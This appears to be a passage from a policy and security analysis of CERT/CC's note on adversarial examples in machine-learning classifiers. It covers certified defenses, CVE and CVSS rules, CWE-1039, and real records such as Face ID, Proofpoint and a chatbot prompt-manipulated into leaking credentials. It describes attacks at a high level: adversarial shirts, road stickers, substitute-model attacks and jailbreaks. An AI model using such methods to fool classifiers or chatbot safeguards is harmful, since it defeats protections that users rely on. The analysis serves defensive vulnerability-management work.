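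But CERT/CC's wording is broader than the evidence supports. Tramèr and colleagues say the inventors of the 13 defenses had not shown that their ideas have merit, but explicitly do not claim that the ideas have none. More importantly, Athalye and colleagues left two defenses out of their study because these came with proofs. RobustBench makes a similar exception. Because defenses that are random or block the gradient often just make gradient attacks harder, its entry rules discourage them, "except those that can present concrete provable guarantees". The best-known defense with such guarantees, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to the input before the model classifies it. This counts as pre-processing under the note's wording, and it works even when the attacker knows everything about it.

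### Defenses that come with a proof

Randomized smoothing makes any classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the input can only slightly change how often each label comes up, so if one label leads by a wide margin, a small change can't alter the result.

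Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how small in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the winning label to at least a share p of all noisy copies (with p above one half), then the label cannot change within a distance of

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, such as 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a share of 90% guarantees that the label stays the same up to a distance of 0.32. The guarantee holds against every attack within that distance, including ones not yet invented.

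The radius is small, however. A change of length 0.32, spread evenly over the 150,000 or so values of a 224-by-224 color picture, moves each value by about a fifth of one brightness level out of 255. The attacks in the ImageNet tests can move every value by four levels, a change of length about 6.1. To guarantee a label at that distance with a share of 90%, σ would have to be about 4.8, nearly five times the range from black to white. No classifier could recognize anything through so much noise. A sticker that changes 1,000 values by half the range makes a change of length about 16, which is even further outside the guarantee.

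Certifying a label also takes a lot of computation, because the system can only estimate p by sampling, and it has to repeat the sampling for every picture it certifies. If it classifies 1,000 noisy copies of a picture and they all get the same label, it can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is 3.81σ, so a hundred times as much computation increases the largest possible radius by only about half.

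Other methods prove robustness by calculating limits on what the network can output for any input within ε. RobustBench lists one such network, from a 2020 conference paper, at ε = 8/255. Its developers can prove that it classifies 32.24% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly however an attacker alters them within that limit. The best known attack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proven figure is at most 0.4 percentage points below the true one. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, less than half the score of an ordinary network. Few buyers would want a network that inaccurate, which may be why CERT/CC left such methods out, but the note would have been more useful with a sentence explaining the choice.

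A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same within a given radius of the input. The label may still be wrong, and an attacker can make changes larger than the radius. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" by Ghiasi and colleagues as breaking certified defenses. The attack makes changes that exceed the certified radius but still look natural to a person, so it doesn't disprove the mathematics.

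The current US government guidance on these attacks, from NIST (2025), is broader than the note. NIST names three kinds of defense that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification (mathematically proving properties of a model's output). It warns that the first two reduce accuracy and that formal verification takes too much computation for many uses. It also describes recent work on provable defenses that include a pre-processing step, in which a pretrained model removes noise from a picture.

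NIST agrees with CERT/CC on the overall outlook. Widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in modern cryptography, and researchers have begun to prove limits on what common mitigations can achieve. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a NIST slide presentation, Vassilev (2025) goes further and says that these results make security "intractable". That is too strong as a general statement, because proofs of robustness exist for small changes to the input.

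### Layers around the model

If a model will sometimes be wrong, its owner has to limit the harm from its mistakes. CERT/CC's second recommendation is "standard defense in depth", the practice of using several protections so that an attacker has to get past all of them. The note covers this in only a few sentences, which stress security tools such as malware detectors because attackers routinely send them input. For details, CERT/CC refers readers to a 2019 Software Engineering Institute guide on evaluating machine-learning tools for cybersecurity, CMU/SEI-2019-TR-005, of which Spring was the lead author. Spring and colleagues cite the guide in their workshop paper to support continuous monitoring and evaluation of a tool, together with a proper risk assessment.

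The workshop paper is more concrete. It suggests changing the surroundings, the sensor and the software around the model, and also running a separate monitor alongside the model. Its example is a T-shirt on which Xu and colleagues had printed a pattern that hid the wearer from two popular person detectors. An intruder wearing this shirt could try to slip in behind an employee at the door described in the comments to NIST, which has a badge reader and a people counter.

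**Environment.** The company can require everyone in the building to wear a uniform, which rules out the shirt. Spring and colleagues add that it should enforce the rule without machine learning, for example by having a guard check uniforms. A turnstile that lets through one person at a time would help more, and might make the people counter unnecessary.

An infrared camera, with a detector trained on infrared images, picks up body heat instead of printed colors. An intruder could in theory make clothing with a misleading heat pattern, but that is much harder than printing a shirt.

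Software could blur each video frame or search it for suspicious patterns before passing it to the model. CERT/CC rejects this kind of pre-processing in the note, and the same objection applies here. Such a filter may stop an attacker who downloaded a pattern from the internet, but probably not one who can practice on a copy of the filter.

A run-time monitor, which is a separate program, could watch for adversarial patterns or for a person who vanishes between frames, and call a guard. Checking for adversarial patterns is a weak defense. NIST reports that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that later work found detection as difficult as defense. Checking for people who vanish is more promising because it relies on how people move rather than on what an attack looks like.

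After the model counts the people on camera, the door controller could refuse to open an inner door unless that count agrees with the number of badges and with a scale in the floor. The shirt would still fool the camera, but the scale would register the intruder's weight.

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If the shirt fools the camera half the time and the floor scale misses one intruder in ten, only 5% of intruders get past both, provided the two failures are unrelated. A second camera with a similar network would add much less, since Papernot and colleagues found that one adversarial example often fools several models. Each layer also gives an attacker another target. Spring and colleagues mention an attacker who tampers with the data a company uses to check its model, so that the company thinks the model is getting worse and wastes money retraining it.

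Evidence from a real deployment suggests that layered defenses can be more useful than a robust model. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. It combines several models that examine different aspects of a page's image, and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers looked at 4,600 of these uncertain cases and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the image, without calculating any gradients. The study covers only uncertain cases, so it doesn't show how many pages fooled the detector completely. But the analysts had a chance to catch these 100, and adversarial training with a small ε would have done little against cropping.

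Attackers on face recognition have been just as crude. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, and photographs or videos of other people. US prosecutors say one man got fake driver's licenses past ID.me by wearing wigs. A company facing attackers like these should probably pay for human review and a second form of identification before adversarial training.

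## Does the flaw qualify for a CVE identifier?

The flaw probably qualified under the rules in force in 2020. Spring and colleagues applied those rules in their workshop paper and concluded that the note seemed to deserve a CVE-ID. But when they discussed it with CERT/CC's analysts, several people in the group preferred to treat the flaw as a category of weakness. The paper makes no recommendation, and the note still has no CVE-ID. The CVE Program has since rewritten its rules, and an identifier for gradient descent itself would now be harder to justify.

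### What an identifier would change

A flaw needs a CVE-ID to enter the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Federal patching duties also depend on CVE-IDs, and many other organizations require their staff to promptly fix flaws that have them. Scanning tools rely on CVE-IDs too. For example, if a scanner finds that a web server runs Apache 2.2.31, it can look up that version, find CVE-2017-9788 and report that the server needs an update. Spring and colleagues write that CVE-IDs drive this work more than the vulnerabilities themselves do.

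A scanner could not do the same for gradient descent. Companies already struggle to track the software libraries inside the products they use, and a training method is harder to trace than a library. Spring and colleagues expected that staff would have to mark the affected systems in the company's inventory by hand, at least for some years. If nobody did, the CVE-ID would have no effect on anyone's work.

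Spring and colleagues did not expect many new identifiers, because there are few training algorithms compared with products. Two algorithms with the same type of flaw would each get their own identifier, just as two web browsers do when both have a buffer overflow. Someone would still have to assess the reports, and most vulnerability analysts don't know machine learning. The researchers suggested a specialized response team for open-source machine learning, like those that exist for industrial control systems.

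### Is it a vulnerability?

Version 3.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* took effect on 5 March 2020 (CVE Program, *CNA Rules, Version 3.0 Now in Effect*, 2020), two weeks before CERT/CC published the note. The rules had no strict definition of a vulnerability and left most decisions to the CNA, but they offered three grounds for calling something a vulnerability.

Under rule 7.1.1, every CNA must accept a product owner's judgment that something is a vulnerability. Gradient descent has no owner. Spring and colleagues thought this should not be a big problem, since people can still identify vulnerabilities in software whose makers have abandoned it. The comparison is loose, because abandoned software still has code and version numbers. But the rule only prevents others from overruling an owner, so having no owner doesn't disqualify a flaw.

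Under rule 7.1.2, a CNA should treat anything that violates a product's security policy as a vulnerability. Spring and colleagues suggest that a classifier's acceptable error rate could be such a policy. An attacker who submits inputs that would otherwise be rare could push the rate of misses or false alarms above what the owner accepts. They admit that security analysts may find statistical policies like this hard to reason about.

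A bigger difficulty is that an error rate is an average. Suppose a company accepts a people counter that misses up to 10 people in every 10,000, and it normally misses 5. If an intruder in a specially printed shirt also gets past it, the count rises to 6, so the attack succeeds while the error rate stays within the policy. A better policy would rule out a particular error, such as failing to count a person who has no badge. The company need not have written this down, since CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability includes implicit policies. But this policy is specific to a company using the program to monitor its door, and a pharmacy using the same program to measure its lines would not have it.

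Under rule 7.1.3, a CNA that receives a report of "a new vulnerability" with a negative impact may treat it as a vulnerability. Spring and colleagues argue that misclassification will be harmless in some systems but is likely to affect security in others. They don't discuss the word "new", which is hard to apply to a flaw that researchers had studied for years, or the fact that nobody had reported the flaw to CERT/CC. They conclude that the best case for calling it a vulnerability combines rules 7.1.2 and 7.1.3 with the CNA's own discretion. That case is reasonable, but it only permits and somewhat encourages CERT/CC to call the flaw a vulnerability, because the only mandatory rule of the three requires a product owner.

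### One identifier or thousands?

The next question is how many CVE-IDs the flaw should get. Rule 7.2.5 applies when a product is vulnerable because it uses the functionality or specification of another product. The rules define "product" broadly here, to include standards, programming interfaces and protocols. They don't mention algorithms, but Spring and colleagues point out that MD5 already had an identifier, CVE-2004-2761. The rule has three branches:

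- If there is a secure way to use the functionality, each vulnerable implementation must get its own CVE-ID.
- If there is no secure way, a single CVE-ID must cover them all.
- If the CNA is uncertain, each vulnerable codebase should get its own.

Spring and colleagues explain the difference by comparing gradient descent with floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle fractions. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly different from 0.3. A program that relies on an exact answer can go wrong, and sometimes an attacker can exploit the error. But programmers know how to avoid this, and a secure coding standard for C has rules for it. Floating-point arithmetic therefore does not need its own CVE-ID, though a program that handles it badly gets one, as with CVE-2006-6499.

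Nobody knows how to train a secure model by gradient descent, so no coding standard explains how to do it. A developer who does everything right still gets a model that an attacker can fool. Spring and colleagues therefore chose the second branch, with one CVE-ID covering all systems that use gradient descent.

The answer depends on what counts as a secure way to use gradient descent. For example, a neural network might predict when a sealed machine will wear out, using readings from sensors inside the machine. An attacker who cannot influence those readings cannot send the network an adversarial example, so this is arguably a secure use of gradient descent, although the training is no different. If so, the first branch applies, and CERT/CC would have to assign a separate CVE-ID to each product it knew to be vulnerable. Under the third branch, it would have to do the same if it were unsure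 whether a secure use exists. The single identifier is appropriate only if one is confident that no secure use exists, which is reasonable for classifiers that take input from attackers but not for every model trained with gradient descent.

Spring and colleagues also misdescribe rule 7.2.1 as a ban on duplicate identifiers. The rule forbids using one CVE-ID for several vulnerabilities that could be fixed separately. Adversarial training of one company's network does nothing for another company's, but it is only a mitigation, so it does not show that the networks can be fixed separately and therefore need separate CVE-IDs.

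### The remaining rules

The other requirements for assignment were easier to meet. CERT/CC may assign CVE-IDs for flaws it handles as a coordinator, and this flaw was already public and had no CVE-ID. Customers control many of the systems that contain the flaw, which allows a CNA to assign an identifier even for a product it does not own. Gradient descent is also publicly available, although nobody licenses it.

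Spring and colleagues end with rule 7.4.8, which they say requires CNAs to consider only the factors listed in the rules. The rule's actual wording is that CNAs "should not consider" other factors. If a CNA considers them anyway and somebody appeals, the CNA above it should assign the identifier. CERT/CC was therefore under pressure to assign a CVE-ID but was not strictly required to.

The paper does not test the note against the next chapter of the rules, on what a CVE entry must contain. Every entry must name an affected product and its affected or fixed versions. CERT/CC named no products, and gradient descent is an algorithm without versions. CERT/CC might have listed the algorithm as the product and marked every version as affected. Without doing so, it could not have submitted a complete entry, so the paper should have addressed the point.

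### Why several analysts disagreed

The people who preferred a weakness category kept returning to the question of ownership. Spring and colleagues considered whether patent law could settle it. In general, a company can patent a specific model for a specific purpose, but not an algorithm such as logistic regression. But something unpatentable may still have an owner in the CVE Program's sense if a standards body maintains it. The group could not resolve the question to its satisfaction.

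Another concern was that some models are much more exposed to attackers than others, so a product's owner cannot tell whether anyone can exploit it just from knowing that it contains a model trained by gradient descent. This is the best objection, because it also casts doubt on the claim that there is no secure way to use gradient descent.

The analysts also worried about policies that require an organization to promptly fix every flaw with a CVE-ID. Organizations could not fix this one, because the only known remedy amounted to defense in depth. Many of the analysts therefore found it easier to see the flaw as a weakness, which has no deadline for a fix.

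This last objection concerns what organizations do with CVE-IDs rather than whether the flaw qualifies for one, and rule 7.4.8 discourages CNAs from considering such things. It is still a practical problem, and it would burden the more careful organizations. Since scanners would not detect the flaw, a company that had listed its classifiers would have a known vulnerability it could not fix, while a company that had never looked would appear unaffected.

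Spring and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the rules should change or the profession should adapt its intuitions.

### A severity score of 10

A CVE-ID usually comes with a CVSS score, so Spring and colleagues tried to work one out. The form on CERT/CC's page, with its blank ratings and misleading 0, is for version 2 of CVSS. They used version 3.1, whose base score should reflect the "reasonable worst case impact" of a flaw. It has eight ratings, and the specification assigns a number to each possible choice:

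| Rating | Their choice | Reason | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Some attackers can force a misclassification remotely | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | An attacker can automate the attack | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | An attacker may be able to submit inputs without logging in | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | The user does not have to do anything | 0.85 |
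| Scope | Changed | Fooling the model can change what a car or robot does | Changes the formula |
| Confidentiality | None | They left it out, since the score reaches the maximum without it | 0 |
| Integrity | High | The model gives false answers | 0.56 |
| Availability | High | A Tesla forced to change lanes could crash | 0.56 |

The formulas are in the NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. The first four values give the exploitability:

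8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The last three are combined into a base figure for the damage:

1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.806

Because the scope is "changed", the impact is then:

7.52 × (0.806 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.806 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 5.76

The two results add up to about 9.64. A changed scope also multiplies the total by 1.08, making 10.4, which the formula caps at 10.0. The pppd flaw, which could give an attacker full control of a machine, scored 9.3, though on the older version of the scale. The classifier flaw would score 9.4 on that version with equivalent ratings.

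Spring and colleagues thought a CVSS score of 10.0 was probably unreasonable, or at least out of line with other vulnerabilities' scores. They suspected that CVSS was unsuited to the flaw, but were not sure, since the flaw might have been especially bad. People had already complained that CVSS did not work well for industrial control systems, medical devices and robots. The problem is worse for an algorithm, because it has so many uses that nobody can say what a "reasonable" worst case would be.

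Their method also inflated the score by combining the ease of attacking one kind of system with the damage from attacking another. An attacker can send a doctored audio file to a transcription service over the internet, but has to be at the road to put stickers on it. Scoring each attack separately gives lower numbers. The audio attack gets 7.5 if it is rated as a network attack that only makes the transcription wrong. The stickers get 7.3 if the attack vector is "physical" and the other ratings stay the same. Even "physical" is a poor fit, since it is meant for attackers who handle the device itself, and the stickers never touch the car. The case of a customer in a hat throwing off the pharmacy's people counter would score about 2.4, rated as a physical attack with a minor loss of integrity and no change of scope.

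The same flaw can score from 2.4 to 10.0, depending on the product. Any single score would mislead most people who used it to decide what to fix first. Spring and colleagues note that many organizations treat the base score as an important factor in that decision, although it is explicitly not meant to set priorities on its own.

Spring and colleagues recommended a different method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), of which Spring was the lead author. Each organization answers a series of questions about its own situation to decide, for example, whether to act now or wait, rather than using one score computed for everyone. This suits an algorithm better because the pharmacy and the carmaker can reach different decisions. *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, the CVE Program's 2026 plan for letting leading AI companies assign CVE-IDs to flaws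 they discover, recommends adding an SSVC analysis where practical.

### Would the answer be different today?

The CVE Program replaced the 2020 rules in May 2024 and has revised the new ones twice since. The current version, *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026. Several of its provisions would have helped the case for a CVE-ID.

CNAs should now assign identifiers "whether or not a Fix is available", which addresses part of the analysts' objection about deadlines. They must not base the decision solely on the type of technology, and the rules include artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples. In the We Speak CVE interview *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, members of the program's board discuss this principle as "technology neutral" assignment.

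Under the rules, something can also become a vulnerability because the world around it changes. One of their examples is MD5, which became insecure as computers grew more powerful. This reasoning is similar to Householder's argument about old buildings and new aircraft. It would also help answer the complaint that researchers had known about adversarial examples for years.

A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should "err on the side of assignment", so that people can identify and discuss an issue that resembles a vulnerability. CERT/CC's staff remained divided after discussing the note at length, so this rule would have favored assigning a CVE-ID.

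Other provisions make it harder to assign an identifier. The program's definition of a vulnerability, which it now has, begins with "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product". CERT/CC wrote that its note "does not describe any specific instance", so the note seems to fail this part. The note better fits the second half of the definition, which repeats CERT/CC's wording about conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy. The rules don't specify whether a flaw has to satisfy both halves.

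A CVE record must also name at least one affected product. CERT/CC's current documentation defines a product as a software or hardware system that a vendor or manufacturer releases, which excludes gradient descent. MD5 is not a system either, but it has a published specification and the backing of a standards body, so it is easier to treat as a product.

Rule 4.1.6 would exclude some of the classifiers that the note is most concerned with. Under it, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or a particular implementation has a specific flaw. So a spammer who gets a message past a filter has not found a vulnerability, and neither has someone who disguises a malicious program from a malware detector. A spam filter that stops most spam is still worth having, so it probably does not count as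 fundamentally ineffective, although one could argue that it does if an attacker can always fool it, as CERT/CC claims.

A similar rule excludes physical attacks unless the product has a security feature or policy meant to resist them. The rule seems to be mainly about attacks by people with access to the hardware, but a CNA might apply it to stickers on a road. A face-recognition lock would have a better chance of qualifying because its purpose is to keep the wrong people out.

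The rule for choosing between one identifier and several has hardly changed. A single CVE-ID is still mandatory if there is no secure way to use the functionality, and separate ones are mandatory if there is. Individual CNAs can be stricter in practice. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE Criteria*, which covers software for the Erlang programming language, requires that a change to the affected product itself can address the problem and that an attacker can exploit the flaw in a normal, supported setup. A note about every classifier trained by gradient descent would be unlikely to meet either condition.

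The program also formed a working group on AI in August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. In January 2025 the group was drafting a document on when AI-related flaws should get CVE-IDs (CVE Board, 2025). By October it had a draft playbook for organizations that release products containing AI. The Board's minutes for that month describe the playbook's main topics as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads, and bugs in the code that loads model files. The group thought most problems lay in applications of AI models and not in the models themselves, whereas CERT/CC's note had placed the vulnerability in a training algorithm. Board members also wanted precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses, a distinction that had divided CERT/CC's staff five years earlier.

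The chip company NVIDIA makes the analysts' case more firmly in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It argues that adversarial inputs exploit a property that machine-learning systems share, so a CVE-ID only repeats that models are open to known attacks, without giving anyone anything to act on. If a small change makes a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, NVIDIA locates the fault in the application, which failed to detect or limit such inputs. NVIDIA also makes AI software, so it has an interest in who is held responsible.

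NVIDIA writes that CVE-IDs are for "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but under the rules CNAs should assign them even when there is no fix. NVIDIA's complaint about repetition is a stronger argument against giving every model its own identifier than against giving the shared flaw a single one. An owner would learn little about their own system from a single identifier, a problem Spring and colleagues already saw.

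If CERT/CC applied for an identifier today, the main obstacle would be the requirement to name a product, since the advice to err on the side of assignment is only a recommendation. CERT/CC could meet this requirement by naming a particular speech-recognition program or car, but the record would then describe a flaw in that product. The current rules probably support the analysts' position on gradient descent itself.

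## Would a weakness category or a product record fit better?

A weakness category suits the general flaw better than a CVE-ID for gradient descent does, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act. A product record can specify which update the product's users should install, though it covers only that product. Spring and colleagues also considered a record for a single trained model, which many products may share. Such a record would allow more specific advice than the note gives, but copies of a model are hard to track.

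### The category that already existed

Some of CERT/CC's analysts thought the flaw deserved a CWE entry. MITRE had already added one, CWE-1039, in March 2018, two years before the note. The current version of *CWE-1039* describes a product that uses machine learning or a similar mechanism to recognize complex inputs, such as images or sound. The product has the weakness if it does not properly detect or handle inputs that someone has altered or constructed to make it recognize the wrong thing.

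CWE-1039 is more accurate than CERT/CC's note in two ways. First, the note places the flaw in the training algorithm, which means every classifier trained by gradient descent has it, while CWE-1039 places the fault in the product. A carmaker could arguably use a fragile classifier and still avoid the weakness if the car checks the camera's lane lines against a map before following them. Second, CWE-1039 applies regardless of how developers trained the model, so replacing a neural network with a decision tree would not exempt a product.

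Its practical advice is worse. MITRE attributes the weakness to too little training data or testing, but the best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench still fails about a quarter of the time under attack, even after training on 300 million extra images. Some of the suggested mitigations are reasonable, such as adversarial training and sending uncertain cases to a person. But MITRE also suggests transforming the input before it reaches the model, without warning that an adaptive attack may defeat this. CERT/CC rejects that kind of pre-processing in its note. MITRE also suggests combining several models, although Papernot and colleagues often fooled a vote among five.

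MITRE rewrote much of the entry in April 2025, and it now covers chatbots as well as image and speech recognition. One of its examples is a "jailbreak", a prompt written to get a chatbot past its safety rules. MITRE equates jailbreaks with prompt injection, which has its own entry, CWE-1427.

In April 2026 MITRE collected 17 entries under *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. Only four are specific to AI, and CWE-1039 is the only one of those four that is not mainly about generative AI. Spring and colleagues had earlier compared MITRE's weakness catalog with Kumar and colleagues' taxonomy, which has 11 kinds of deliberate attack on machine learning, and concluded that MITRE had at least 10 more categories to define. MITRE admits that common attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses that make them possible.

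### What a category can make a defender do

A category has no deadline, no affected versions and nothing for a scanner to look up. It is mainly useful to people who design, buy or test software, and it is more useful when it is specific. A programmer who reads about CWE-120, the category of the pppd flaw, learns to check the size of incoming data before copying it, but nobody can give an equally definite instruction for CWE-1039.

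MITRE lists CWE-1039 as a "class", its second most abstract level, and has not defined any narrower types. It tells analysts to assign the category to a real vulnerability only after careful review, when nothing more specific fits. The *CWE-1039* page in MITRE D3FEND, a companion catalog of defensive techniques, still contains only an invitation to contribute.

Categories can still guide security work. Spring and colleagues name website owners as the one community that does not rely entirely on CVE-IDs. A website's configuration error is usually unique to its owner, so it gets no CVE-ID, and security staff label it with a CWE category or an item from the Top 10 list of web risks published by the nonprofit OWASP. This works because testers know how to check a site for each problem and the owner knows how to correct it. The owner of a classifier can do much less about CWE-1039.

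### CVE-tee

A trained model is easier to identify than an algorithm. It is a file, often with a version number, and people may use it for years. Spring and colleagues call it a model object and explored what would happen if model objects got CVE-IDs, using the patterned T-shirt by Xu and colleagues as their example. They call the imaginary identifier CVE-tee.

The shirt hid its wearer from two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, both trained on a public collection of labeled photographs called COCO. Xu and colleagues did not release their code or specify exactly which trained models they attacked. But anyone can download a trained Faster R-CNN from the software library torchvision and a trained YOLOv2 from another library, darknet. Spring and colleagues thought the published details were enough to conclude that at least these two models were vulnerable. They don't report testing the shirt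 on either model. A real product record ought to require that test, since an attack on one model does not always work on another.

A CVE-tee record could give more specific advice because it could name a product, a version and an attack. The attacker has to wear a pattern that an ordinary camera can see, so Spring and colleagues could suggest uniforms and infrared cameras. Their advice for gradient descent in general was much vaguer. Even the specific advice depends on what the detector is for, since a pharmacy that uses one to count waiting customers can ignore the shirt.

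Working out what else the record should cover is much harder. Faster R-CNN's inventors first released it in 2015 as MATLAB code and later in Python, and other versions exist for PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras. Models trained on COCO with these versions may or may not be similar enough to share a CVE-ID.

Exact copies of a model are easy to recognize, because identical files have identical fingerprints. But a company might download YOLOv2, train it a little more on pictures of its own entrance and build the result into a camera. The extra training changes the parameters, so the fingerprint no longer matches, but the shirt may still work. An analyst can look for pppd's faulty length check in another product's code, but someone has to attack a derived model to find out whether it has the CVE-tee flaw.

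Spring and colleagues also left open whether the identifier should go to the training software or the collection of photographs instead of the model.

### Too many records and too few shared models

One algorithm can produce many models, so Spring and colleagues expected far more CVE-IDs for models than for algorithms. They still predicted no more than several hundred a year, a small share of the total. That prediction is hard to reconcile with their statement in the same paper that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defenses. If so, every machine-learning system would have an open CVE-ID from the day of its release. Their prediction is plausible only if people file records just for popular models and demonstrated attacks.

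They expected most of these records to get a "critical" severity score, above 9.0. A scorer looking for the worst case can always imagine a general-purpose detector in a car. A few hundred critical records without a patch would slow down the people who sort incoming reports. But this problem may be limited to models with no fixed use. The existing records for Face ID, Proofpoint and Windows Hello have scores between 3.7 and 6.8, probably because each product has a known job and the scorer did not have to imagine one.

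Spring and colleagues also worried that researchers would see a CVE-ID as a black mark and stop releasing their models. Researchers might find the identifier pointless too, since nobody could tell them which lines of code to change. Spring and colleagues were still fairly hopeful, because makers of medical devices had gone through a similar change, with "fits and starts", helped by government regulation and an industry group that shares security information. The comparison is weak, though, because a company that sells pacemakers has to accept the rules of its market, while an academic who gives a model away can keep the next one private.

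### Three real records

CVE-IDs for products with a faulty or exposed model already exist:

| | Apple Face ID | Proofpoint Email Protection | Windows Hello |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-ID | CVE-2019-8760 | CVE-2019-20634 | CVE-2025-26644 |
| What failed | A fake face could unlock the phone | Visible spam scores let attackers copy the model | An attacker could get past the login check |
| Who assigned it | Apple | MITRE | Microsoft |
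| CVSS score | 6.8 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Weakness category | CWE-287, improper authentication | CWE-697, incorrect comparison | CWE-1039 |
| Vendor's response | Better models in iOS 13 | Advice on settings | Windows updates, with no explanation of the change |

Apple's phones use Face ID to recognize their owners. In *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019), Apple credits Wish Wu, of the Chinese payments company Ant Financial, with discovering that a fake face could fool Face ID. A speaker biography from the security conference HITB says the fake face was made of paper. Wu had planned to present a way around Face ID, probably the same one, at another conference, but withdrew the talk at Ant Financial's request. According to 9to5Mac's *Cyber researcher cancels Black Hat conference appearance claiming to 'bypass Face ID'* (2019), Wu said the method worked only on the iPhone X and only under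 certain conditions.

The note's formal definition covers small changes to an input, so a fake face does not match it. A fake face is more like the phantoms that fooled a Tesla, because in both cases the system mistakes an imitation for the real thing.

Apple responded by improving the machine-learning models behind Face ID. *CVE-2019-8760* (2019), in the copy kept by Luxembourg's incident response center, CIRCL, lists every version before iOS 13 as affected. iPhone owners therefore knew to install the update, and companies could check which of their phones still needed it. But the problem came back. MITRE's *CVE-2021-30863* (2021) has almost the same description, and Apple fixed that flaw by improving its anti-spoofing models in iOS 15. The security company Tenable lists a third case in *CVE-2023-41069* (2024), which Apple fixed in iOS 17.

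Apple calls each of these a fix, but in CERT/CC's terms they look more like mitigations, since each new model presumably stopped the known fakes but not every possible one. The distinction matters little to the phone's owner, because Apple issued a new record and a new version to install each time someone found a new way in.

The scores are less consistent than the descriptions. The first flaw scored 6.8 as a physical attack that causes a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The third scored 5.5 as a local attack that harms only integrity and requires some action by the user.

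Proofpoint Email Protection filters companies' email, and it wrote its spam scores into the headers, the technical lines at the top of each message. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that an attacker could collect these scores, use them to train a copy of the filter's model, and study the copy to write malicious emails that would score well. This is the substitute-model attack, carried out on a commercial product. NVD published the entry on 30 March 2020, 11 days after CERT/CC's note.

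MITRE, not Proofpoint, assigned the CVE-ID. The vendor and product fields in MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* both contain "n/a", though the description names the product. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint argued that the attack mattered little because the company updated its spam rules every five minutes and most customers also had a newer filter that adjusted its scoring for each recipient. It also said the copied score was only an intermediate result, which the product did not use directly to block spam.

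Proofpoint itself rated the vulnerability 3.7, or low. It counted the leaked information as a small loss of confidentiality and counted no loss of integrity, so the rating leaves out any malicious email that gets through as a result. That choice favors the vendor, because the purpose of the attack was to get email through.

Proofpoint listed all versions of the product as affected and did not announce a new model. It advised customers to reject mail for nonexistent addresses, because another server might otherwise bounce it back to the attacker with the scores attached. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers. Like CERT/CC's note, this record lists only mitigations, but an administrator can apply them in the product's settings.

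Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system for Windows, can recognize a user's face or fingerprint. Microsoft published CVE-2025-26644 in April 2025, and the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces it in *CWE-1039*. The description is little more than the category's name with "Windows Hello" added, and it does not explain what an attacker has to show the computer or what Microsoft changed.

The record does list the affected Windows builds precisely. A computer running Windows 11 version 24H2, for example, needs build 26100.3775 or later. This is enough for an administrator, but a researcher can learn almost nothing from it about how the recognition failed. CISA added an assessment using SSVC, the method that Spring and colleagues had recommended for such flaws. CISA found no known exploitation, no way to automate the attack and only partial impact.

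### How many CVE-IDs cite CWE-1039?

Three CVE records cited CWE-1039 in July 2026. GCVE lists six, but three of those are GitHub's copies of the same records. Another index, cve.yack.one's *CWE-1039*, also lists three.

Only Windows Hello clearly fits the category's original meaning. The second, CVE-2025-3578, concerns a chatbot in a product called AiDex. A logged-in user could manipulate the chatbot's prompts to list other people's credentials and create or change accounts. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, assigned the identifier and scored the flaw 9.3. It rated the attack as needing no login, although it described the attacker as logged in. Version 1.7 of AiDex fixed the flaw.

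The third, CVE-2023-20071, is a flaw in how Cisco's Snort software inspects file transfers. An attacker can send specially made traffic to get a harmful file past the inspection. In its description, Cisco attributes the flaw to one Snort module and does not mention machine learning. Cisco may have chosen CWE-1039 because the software fails to recognize something harmful.

The category is therefore a poor way to find real cases. Someone searching it for products with fooled classifiers would find an apparently ordinary bug in Cisco's software and miss all three Face ID flaws. They would also miss the Proofpoint case unless they also searched CWE-697, one of the two broader categories above CWE-1039.

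### Do vendors accept these reports?

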